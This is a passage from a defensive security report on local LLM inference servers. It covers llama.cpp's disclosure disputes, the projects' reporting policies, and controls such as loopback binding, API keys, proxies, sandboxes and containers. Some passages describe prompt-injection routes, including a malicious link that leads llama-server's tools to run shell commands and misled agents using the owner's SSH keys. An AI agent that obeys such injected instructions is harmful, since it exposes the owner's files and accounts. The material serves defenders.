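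The developers also considered security in individual changes. They made the server's default CORS policy stricter when tools are on, and isolated the JavaScript tool from the rest of the web interface. This is informal threat modelling, but owners still lack a single document that sets out all the assumptions, which would let them check whether those assumptions hold on their own machines.

### Cyera's disclosure timeline

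Cyera's researchers had been reporting flaws to llama.cpp since well before the policy changed. Tokarev and Itach give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | Cyera reports the overflow in preparing a batch of tokens |
| 20 October 2025 | Cyera asks MITRE for CVE numbers |
| 17 December 2025 | llama.cpp's developers replace the Android sample code |
| 21 December 2025 | They introduce the idle-server flaw along with the sleep feature |
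| 5 January 2026 | They close the batch report without a fix |
| 7 January 2026 | Cyera submits the Android reports, and the developers close them the same day |
| About April 2026 | Cyera reports the idle-server flaw |
| About May 2026 | The developers close that report without a fix |
| 7 May 2026 | VulnCheck reserves ten CVE numbers |
| 1 June 2026 | Cyera finds five of the ten flaws still unpatched |
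| 7 August 2026 | Cyera publishes its findings |

The batch report stayed open for 176 days, almost twice the 90 days the maintainers asked for. They closed it six days before the January changes narrowed the policy's scope, so the narrower scope can't have been the formal reason. The flaw was also in the core library, which the new policy still covered. The maintainers may have thought that programs calling the function should check their own numbers first, but Tokarev and Itach don't report what reason the maintainers gave.

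Closing the Android reports quickly is easier to defend, because the developers had removed the code three weeks earlier. However, apps that had copied the code kept the flaws.

The closure of the idle-server report is the hardest to explain, because the report concerned a memory error that a stranger might trigger over the network, which ngxson had said the programme should cover. The developers might have considered the sleep feature experimental, or they might have stopped handling private reports by then. The dates of the closure and the policy change are too vague to tell.

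Cyera also had trouble getting CVEs from MITRE, which issued request numbers in October and November 2025 but never assigned CVEs, despite months of follow-up. Many security tools and Linux distributions track flaws by CVE number, so they were unlikely to notice these flaws before VulnCheck stepped in.

This is one side's account of a dispute, and it comes from a company that was promoting a conference talk. But the dates are specific enough for the maintainers to contest, and the code shows that several of the flaws remained. Tokarev and Itach don't say whether they submitted their own patches to llama.cpp.

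### The move to public reports

By mid-2026, llama.cpp's maintainers had stopped taking private reports. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, an undated write-up of a bug in reading GGUF files, quotes their instructions: "Emails will be ignored... submit patches as public PRs" (pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can read). Corona followed the same instructions in July and reported the malicious-link attack as a public issue. Neither source gives the maintainers' reasons.

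The write-up's author also made a 96-byte model file that declares 500 billion numbers. llama.cpp tries to reserve about 2 TB of memory for them, fails, and shuts down the whole program. The bug doesn't corrupt memory or let anyone run code, and the author accepts that reviewers might give it a low priority. The write-up lists three other recent reports about GGUF-reading code, each describing a different mistake. Volunteer maintainers have to understand all of these reports to work out which matter.

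Public reporting has had mixed results. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* describes a crash in the template parser and notes that someone reported it to the project in an issue but got no response. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) records that the GitHub issue for another flaw, in the RPC server, closed automatically because nobody had responded to it for a while. Debian lists its own package as vulnerable to the RPC flaw.

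The developers handled a more serious RPC flaw, CVE-2026-137567, better. They released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck announced the flaw, as Faisal reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026). The server skipped a bounds check if a client sent an empty array, which could let the client write to memory outside the buffer and perhaps run code. Only builds from b11450 to b12657 had the flaw, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026). Build 11433 was current in October, so the developers probably fixed the flaw within two months of introducing it.

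Some researchers still expected to report privately. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists a llama.cpp flaw, rated CVSS 8.1, that Zero Day Initiative reported to the vendor on 22 May with a 19 September deadline for a fix. Such a deadline has little effect if nobody at the project reads private reports.

### The case for the maintainers

llama.cpp's maintainers were dealing with a problem that affected much of open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search for flaws in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). A day later, Stanley added that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports and left the bug bounty site HackerOne,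 according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

Stanley suspected that any flaw someone finds using a language model is easy for others to find too, which would make secrecy pointless. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) makes a stronger version of this argument. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language and taught new members that they owed researchers a quick response, because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Valsorda argues that this insight and confidentiality are less valuable now that attackers and maintainers can run the same models, and that the hard part is working out which reports are real.

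llama.cpp's move to public reports looked unusual in July, but by December it was close to the Linux kernel's practice. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the kernel developers' new guide, published with Linux 7.4. Bugs found with AI now go through the public process with no embargo. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) attributes this to so many people finding the same bugs that secrecy mainly delays the fix.

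In a May exchange archived by Openwall (2026), a company called ROI AI argued that filtering security reports with AI agents was easy and very effective. A sceptic replied that junk had already overwhelmed maintainers of major packages. Automated filtering could help, but someone still has to decide what the project considers a vulnerability before an agent can sort the reports.

In a July message also archived by Openwall, another participant made the related point that projects often don't document which failures matter for security, so researchers cautiously report real but harmless bugs in private. A written threat model could therefore save maintainers work as well as help users. llama.cpp's January list did some of this by specifying what researchers should not send, but it was much less useful to an owner deciding whether to turn on `--tools`.

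The arguments for public reporting are strong, but they apply once someone has found a flaw. They are not reasons to release a new feature without describing its dangers. A page on who can call the tools, and with what rights, would have taken far less time to write than a few months of reports took to review.

### How vLLM and Ollama compare

vLLM, an inference server used mainly by organisations, has a more formal process. vLLM's security policy has a section headed "Threat model", which links to a separate guide to the project's security assumptions and recommendations. A vulnerability management team sorts reports into four classes:

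| Severity | Typical flaw | Usual CVSS score | How the developers fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger can run code without any interaction | 9.0 or higher | In private |
| High | Code execution that needs special conditions or some trust | 7.0 to 8.9 | In private |
| Moderate | Denial of service, with no code execution or data breach | 4.0 to 6.9 | In public |
| Low | Minor leaks, or flaws that need local access and do little harm | Below 4.0 | In public |

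vLLM's rules reserve embargoes for the flaws that could do the most damage. Under them, llama-server's idle-server flaw would probably have been fixed privately, since it scores 9.2 or 8.1 depending on the CVSS version. The DRY sampler crash could have been fixed in a public pull request. llama.cpp's January policy excluded server crashes from vulnerability reports, while vLLM's developers put them in a separate class.

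vLLM's team can also warn companies that ship the software a few days before releasing a fix. llama.cpp's policy describes no such arrangement, although LM Studio, Ollama and hundreds of smaller projects use its code. A private warning is harder to offer when every fix begins as a public pull request.

A better policy doesn't guarantee a safer program, since vLLM was one of the eight programs that Duma's web page could exploit in 2025. vLLM's maintainers have advantages that llama.cpp's volunteers may lack, including a dedicated vulnerability team and users with their own security departments.

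Ollama's security policy mostly covers how to report vulnerabilities. *Security*, from version 0.9.0, asks people to email the maintainers instead of opening a public issue, and to allow "sufficient time" for a fix. It also gives general advice, such as keeping Ollama up to date.

How well this works seems to depend on the report. Ollama sent Cyera a proposed fix for its memory leak within 23 days, though the release notes left the fix out. A report from Nicholas Zubrisky of Trend Research fared much worse. The flaw was in `downloadBlob`, a function whose missing check let an attacker crash the server without logging in. The advisory, ZDI-26-403, gives this history in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026):

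- On 28 May 2025, Zero Day Initiative sent the report to Ollama.
- On 4 July, it asked Ollama to confirm receipt.
- On 9 September, it told Ollama that it intended to publish.
- On 8 July 2026, it published the flaw, with no fix to recommend.

The advisory records no reply from Ollama in those 406 days. Zero Day Initiative let ten of those months pass after announcing that it would publish, and it doesn't explain why. The flaw can only crash the server, so the harm was probably small, but the maintainers couldn't have known that without reading the report.

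### From one user to a network and then to agents

llama-server's features arrived one at a time, and each made the same assumption carry more weight. A stranger who reaches a server that only generates text can do limited harm, but one who reaches a server with a shell can take over the owner's account. The port and the default address haven't changed, but the damage from a mistake has.

The documentation also describes several kinds of user. The llama.cpp server README, in a copy from May 2026, lists "multi-user support" among its main features. According to llama.cpp's developer documentation, router mode, which ngxson (2025) merged on 1 December, runs several copies of the server behind one address. These features suit an office or a research group. But six weeks after the merge, ngxson described the router as part of using llama-server like a desktop app. The January policy also listed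 it among the features not recommended for untrusted environments. A small company could reasonably read the feature list and conclude that the whole program was meant for shared use.

The malicious-link attack arose from two changes, neither of them unreasonable on its own. In October 2025, a contributor let links submit a first message. About half a year later, the addition of tools made that feature a possible way to run commands. Someone who had listed every way text could reach the model before adding a shell would probably have noticed the problem, though this is easier to say now that Corona has found it.

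Threat modelling would have been less likely to catch the idle-server flaw. Tokarev and Itach found it by tracing when the code frees each object. A threat model might have led the developers to review the request-handling code more carefully, but it wouldn't have identified the bug.

When the maintainers narrowed the policy in January, the discussion that day was about MCP and the proxy, and nobody mentioned a built-in shell. That discussion doesn't show that they narrowed the policy to make room for the tools. ngxson wanted the web interface to be as convenient as a desktop app, which is a documented reason for building MCP into the server and avoiding extra setup. The maintainers may also have felt pressure to keep up with other programs that offered agents, but ngxson's goal isn't evidence of that.

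The developers kept working on the problem after releasing the tools, and in August llama.cpp gained more ways to run them away from the owner's files. By then the tools had been available for several months, and an owner who had turned them on in spring would have had to learn about the new options and change their settings to benefit.

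## How the server's access can be limited

An owner can remove most of a local inference server's access and still generate text, and the easiest steps take a few minutes. But no single control deals with all five adversaries. A loopback address, an API key or a login limits who can send requests, but doesn't protect against a malicious model file. Running the server in a separate account, container or virtual machine limits what an attacker gains by taking it over, though a client can still misuse any function the owner leaves on. Limiting access is harder if the server needs a graphics card or the model has to edit the owner's real files.

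### Limiting who can send requests

Restricting the server to the loopback address has no drawback unless the owner wants to use the model from another device. It keeps out other machines, but web pages and other programs on the computer can still connect. Programs run from other users' accounts can connect too, because a loopback port accepts connections from any account on the computer.

A UNIX socket is stricter. File permissions determine which accounts can open it, and a web page can't open it at all, because browsers send a page's requests only to network addresses. However, many chat programs accept only a host name and port, so they need a proxy to connect to the socket.

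An API key takes a little more work because the owner has to enter it in every client. It stops strangers on the network and most attacks from web pages, including DNS rebinding, but not a malicious link that opens the real web interface. Debian's manual page lists an option, `--api-key-file`, that reads keys from a file. Using it is safer than typing the key into the start command, because on Linux other accounts can usually see the commands of running programs. If clients connect over a network, the owner should also encrypt the connection, which llama-server can do with a certificate. Otherwise, anyone watching the traffic could copy the key. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that separate keys don't keep clients' saved conversations apart.

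A reverse proxy is a program such as nginx that accepts requests, checks them and passes them on to the server. It can require a login, which Ollama can't do by itself, and reject unfamiliar host names, which stops DNS rebinding. It can also pass on only the kinds of request people need, such as chat, and refuse others, such as deleting a model or running a tool. The owner has to maintain another program, though, and keep the server on the loopback address or a socket so that nobody can go around the proxy.

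### Limiting what the server can reach

Running the server under its own account protects the owner's private files even if an attacker runs code inside the server. Ollama's Linux installer and Debian's llama-server service already do this. Elsewhere, the owner has to create the account and give it access to the model files and graphics card. A separate account also protects prompts from the owner's other programs, which normally can't read another account's memory or private logs. Those programs can still send requests to the server's port. An attacker inside the server can still read prompts, use the network and open any file that every account can read.

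Making the weight files read-only to the server stops an attacker who briefly controls it from replacing the model or its chat template. Another account must own the files, or the server could restore its own write permission. With Ollama, a read-only model folder should also block altered templates like the one in the NemoClaw attack. Downloads then need a separate program or account, and read-only access doesn't protect against a file that was already malicious when it arrived.

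Blocking the server's outgoing connections makes stolen data harder to send away. llama-server's `--offline` option doesn't block them, so the owner needs to use a firewall or run the server without a network. Downloads, automatic updates and cloud models then stop working. The block helps most against a malicious model file or an injected instruction, because the person who wrote it usually has no other connection to the machine. It helps much less against a malicious client on the network, which can receive stolen data in the server's ordinary replies. Firewall rules are easier to write if the server has its own account, because a rule for one program may not cover other programs it starts.

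### The sandbox in llamafile

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file or connect to another machine. A system-call filter makes the kernel reject calls the program doesn't need. llamafile, which can pack llama.cpp and a model into a single executable file, applies such a filter to itself.

According to Mozilla.ai's *Security* page, a llamafile server on Linux can by default answer connections but not open any. It also can't delete files or start other programs, and it can write only to folders the owner sets for saved conversations and prompt caches. These restrictions don't require administrator rights.

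The server can still read any file that its account can read. The developers allow this because the image or other file a server needs may depend on the request. Adding `--confine-reads` limits reading to the program itself, the folders that hold the weights and a few other locations fixed at startup, so the server cannot read SSH keys. The limit applies to whole folders, so if the owner keeps a model in Downloads, the server can read everything else there too.

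How much the sandbox blocks depends on the platform and mode:

| How llamafile runs | What the sandbox blocks |
|---|---|
| `--server` on Linux, without a graphics card | Outgoing connections, writing files and starting programs |
| The same, with `--confine-reads` | Also reading outside a few folders |
| The same, with tools, the MCP proxy or distributed inference | Writing files and starting programs, but not outgoing connections |
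| `--chat` or `--cli` on Linux, without a graphics card | All network access, and starting programs |
| Default mode, with chat and server in one process | Nothing |
| Any mode with a graphics card | Nothing |
| Any mode on macOS or Windows | Nothing |

The biggest gap is that the sandbox does not apply when the model runs on a graphics card, since Mozilla.ai describes a server with one as the common case in production. An owner can keep the sandbox by forcing the model to run on the main processor, but a large model may then be too slow to use.

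Turning on tools also weakens the sandbox. An attacker who took over the server could read a private file and send it elsewhere, unless the owner had set `--confine-reads`. The sandbox still blocks writing files and starting programs, so `write_file` and `exec_shell_command` shouldn't work.

The sandbox can also be missing without the owner noticing. Llamafile 0.10.0 didn't have one, as Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla's portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* reported in March 2026, though later versions do. Llamafile's *CLI Arguments and Flags* lists a flag, `--unsecure`, that turns it off. If the system doesn't support the sandbox, llamafile logs this and keeps running. mistral.rs can also continue without full isolation in its default `auto` mode, but its `on` mode treats missing isolation as an error, which is safer for an owner who depends on the sandbox.

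Llamafile applies its own restrictions, so someone who distributes a modified copy can leave them out. Mozilla.ai recommends running llamafiles from untrusted sources inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, and the program can access only the folders the owner has shared with it. RamaLama, a tool for running llama.cpp or vLLM, uses containers by default (Red Hat, 2025). It shares the weights read-only, and its `run` command gives the container no network and, when the program exits, deletes anything it wrote. The containers are rootless, meaning an ordinary account starts them, so a program that breaks out doesn't immediately have administrator rights. On a machine with neither Podman nor Docker, however, RamaLama tries to run the model without a container.

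Isolating an inference server doesn't restrict who can send it requests. Docker Model Runner, Docker's tool for local models, runs its inference engines in a container on Linux and in other sandboxes on macOS and Windows. But Docker warns that the tool's interface has no authentication, so any client that can reach it, including another container on the same Docker network, can download and run models.

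All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who controls that kernel still needs a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. A virtual machine usually takes more memory and more work to maintain than a container, and nothing else on the machine can normally use a graphics card assigned to it.

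### Why a graphics card weakens a sandbox

A server uses the graphics card through its driver, which runs partly inside the kernel. A container can hide the owner's documents from the server, but it has to let the server call the driver. A flaw in the driver may then give an attacker control of the whole machine.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, shows how hard this is to avoid. It handles most of a program's system calls itself, so the program rarely deals with the real kernel. For Nvidia cards, though, it passes supported driver calls through to the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it can block calls it doesn't recognise, but a flaw in a permitted call remains exploitable. It also supports only certain driver versions, because Nvidia can change the format of these calls between releases. An owner may therefore have to wait for gVisor to support a new driver before installing its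 security fixes.

Bastide (2025) found two such driver flaws in Nvidia's open-source kernel modules, including `nvidia-uvm`, and showed that an ordinary program could use them to read and change the kernel's memory. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Nvidia fixed several more high-severity flaws affecting Windows and Linux in January 2026.

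The software that connects a container to the GPU can also have flaws that let a program escape the container. Wiz found one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132). Nvidia's *Security Considerations* lists version 1.16.2 as the fix, but Wiz found a way to bypass that fix, and owners then needed version 1.17.4.

An attacker can also exploit the graphics card's memory chips. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary program on an Nvidia RTX A6000 that disturbed the card's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The program could then read other programs' data on the card, including a language model's weights, and eventually gained full control of the host. The attack assumes that the card's error correction is off. Turning it on can slow the card by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory.

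Containers are still useful despite these results, because an attacker who gets into a confined server has to find and exploit one of these additional flaws to reach the owner's files.

### Synacktiv's low-privileged server

The server that Senges set up at Synacktiv combines most of these controls. Its purpose was to let several teams use a model on confidential data without any route for the data to leave over the network. A request travels like this:

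1. An employee opens an SSH tunnel through a gateway machine. SSH handles the login and the encryption.
2. The tunnel leads to nginx, which listens only on the server machine's loopback address.
3. nginx compares the request with a list of 11 permitted functions and refuses anything else.
4. It passes permitted requests through a UNIX socket to llama-server, which runs in a rootless Podman container.

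Senges removed rights from the server at several levels:

| What the server lost | How Senges removed it |
|---|---|
| Network access | A container with no network |
| The rights of a normal account | A user ID on the host that doesn't even have the rights of the account that starts the container |
| The ability to change the weights | A read-only model folder |
| The ability to gain more rights later | Podman's `NoNewPrivileges` setting |
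| Administrator abilities and unrelated files | AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts a program to listed resources and logs what it blocks |
| Other teams' graphics cards | One card per team, with device permissions to match |

Most of the trouble came from the graphics card. Nvidia's driver has settings that restrict who can use its device files, but they didn't work for `nvidia-uvm`. Senges got around this with a small background service that waited for the file to appear and then changed its permissions. A later switch to Vulkan removed the need for that file. Nvidia's explanation of what each kernel module does was in the desktop package but not the server one.

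The list of permitted functions turned out to be especially good protection, even against flaws reported after Senges published it in March 2026. It leaves out the function for restoring saved conversations, which Ibrahim and colleagues later exploited, as well as `/tokenize` and `/apply-template`, two routes to one of Cyera's use-after-free errors. The list has to allow chat requests, so attackers could still reach flaws in handling them, such as the DRY sampler crash.

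The published configuration has some gaps. The SSH tunnel opens a loopback port on the employee's laptop, where a web page could try to reach it, and the nginx example doesn't check the `Host` header, though adding that check would take only a few lines. nginx also doesn't require a login of its own, so any account on the server machine can use the model.

Senges reserved separate memory slots for four conversations so that users on the same card wouldn't share cached data. But by default, llama-server can assign a new prompt to the slot whose earlier prompt it most closely matches, regardless of who sent it. A colleague might therefore still be able to guess another user's prompts from response times. Turning off prompt caching with `--no-cache-prompt` should remove most of the timing difference, but would make long conversations slower.

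Senges acknowledges that the container shares the host's kernel, that all the teams' servers share the `nvidiactl` device, and that only Nvidia can inspect some parts of its Vulkan software. Virtual machines would have isolated the teams better, but Senges rejected them because they would run more slowly and be harder to manage and upgrade. That choice seems reasonable for a server with no internet access and no tools.

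### Running only the tools somewhere else

llama-server's `--tools-runtime` option confines the built-in tools by running them in a different place from the server. llama.cpp's August 2026 change added Podman and SSH to the existing Docker support:

| Setting | Where the tools run |
|---|---|
| `docker:<image>` or `podman:<image>` | A new container, which the server reuses for every call and removes when it exits |
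| `docker-container:<id>` or `podman-container:<id>` | A container that is already running |
| `ssh:<target>` | Another account or machine that the owner can reach over SSH |

In a new container, a shell command that reads `.ssh` reads the container's folder instead of the owner's. But the server reuses the container, so an injected instruction in one conversation could leave something behind that affects the next. The owner has more control when using an existing container, which they can create with no network and only one shared folder.

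The developers describe the SSH form as "remoting rather than isolation". The tools can do whatever the account they log in to can do, so using the owner's main account on another computer would only move the risk to that computer. An empty account with few rights is much safer. The server has to log in without a password prompt, so an attacker who takes over the server can probably log in to that account too.

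None of these settings confines llama-server itself. A malicious model file can exploit the GGUF parser without calling a tool, so running the tools in a container doesn't protect against it.

Running the server in a container too would solve this, but its permission to control Docker or Podman could restore much of the access that the container removed. The SSH form avoids that problem because it needs only a network connection and a login key.

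### Which controls work against which adversary

In this table, "limits" means that the adversary may still get in but can reach or change less afterwards.

| Control | Network client | Malicious web page | Malicious model provider | Author of untrusted text | Program on the owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback address | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| API key | Stops those without a key | Stops most attacks | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
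| Proxy with a login, `Host` check and permitted functions | Stops strangers, limits users | Stops most attacks | No effect | Limits, if it blocks tool calls | Little effect |
| Separate account | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Read-only weights | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| No outgoing connections | Little effect | Little effect | Limits | Limits | No effect |
| System-call filter | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |
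| Container or virtual machine | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Little effect |
| Tools in a separate container | Limits tool calls | Limits tool calls | Limits tool calls | Limits tool calls | Limits tool calls |

Nothing in the table completely stops a malicious model provider or an author of untrusted text, because the owner loads the model and gives it the document. The remaining protection is to choose model publishers carefully, install updates, and either leave tools off or read each tool request before approving it.

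The server on the MacBook already listens only on the loopback address, and its model has no tools. Adding an API key would stop most web pages from using the server. The main remaining danger is a model file that exploits a flaw in the server and runs code with the owner's permissions. llamafile's sandbox wouldn't help, since it doesn't work on macOS.

The best protection for the effort is probably a second macOS account that runs the server and contains nothing else. Ordinary file permissions should keep that account out of the owner's `.ssh` and Documents folders, even if the owner has given Terminal access to Documents. An attacker could still steal prompts, because the server holds them and can use the internet. If a second account is too inconvenient, a sensible minimum is to use a model from a well-known publisher, install updates promptly and require an API key.

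On a shared GPU machine, the network client is often a colleague with a valid key, and llama.cpp's security policy leaves separating users to whoever runs the machine. A login and a short list of permitted functions are worth setting up first. People who must not see each other's prompts also need separate server processes, because a single process mixes their data in its memory and caches.

Separate processes can be expensive because each normally loads its own copy of the weights. Senges's model takes about 60 GiB, so two copies don't fit on a 96 GB card, and another card costs around €9,000. If users can also run their own programs on the cards, the owner should turn on error correction and update the driver promptly. Teams that really don't trust each other should have separate virtual machines, each with its own card.

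### When the model has to edit real files

An owner who wants the model to reorganise a project has to give it write access to the project folder. If the model then follows an injected instruction or makes a mistake, it can delete or corrupt anything in that folder. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because it protects only files outside the folder.

Docker's sandbox for AI agents runs the agent in a virtual machine but gives it access to the owner's project through a shared folder. In direct mode the agent can change the files in that folder, while in clone mode it works on a copy. Clone mode is safer because the owner can examine the changes before accepting them. This suits software projects, where version control shows each altered line, but works less well for spreadsheets and photographs, where a small harmful change is hard to see.

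Blocking the network keeps the folder's contents from leaving the machine directly, but it doesn't protect them from damage. The owner also needs backups that the model can't reach. A change history stored inside the shared folder isn't enough, since the model could delete that too.

Files from the sandbox can also cause harm after the model has finished, because a project may contain scripts that the owner then runs outside it with full user rights. The owner should check changes to these scripts more carefully than changes to ordinary text, or test the project inside the sandbox first.

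Docker's sandbox can let the agent sign with the owner's SSH keys without seeing them, so the agent can't copy them. But while the sandbox is running, a misled agent may still be able to use the keys to log in to the owner's other computers or change code stored online. An owner who only wants help editing files can leave access to the keys off.
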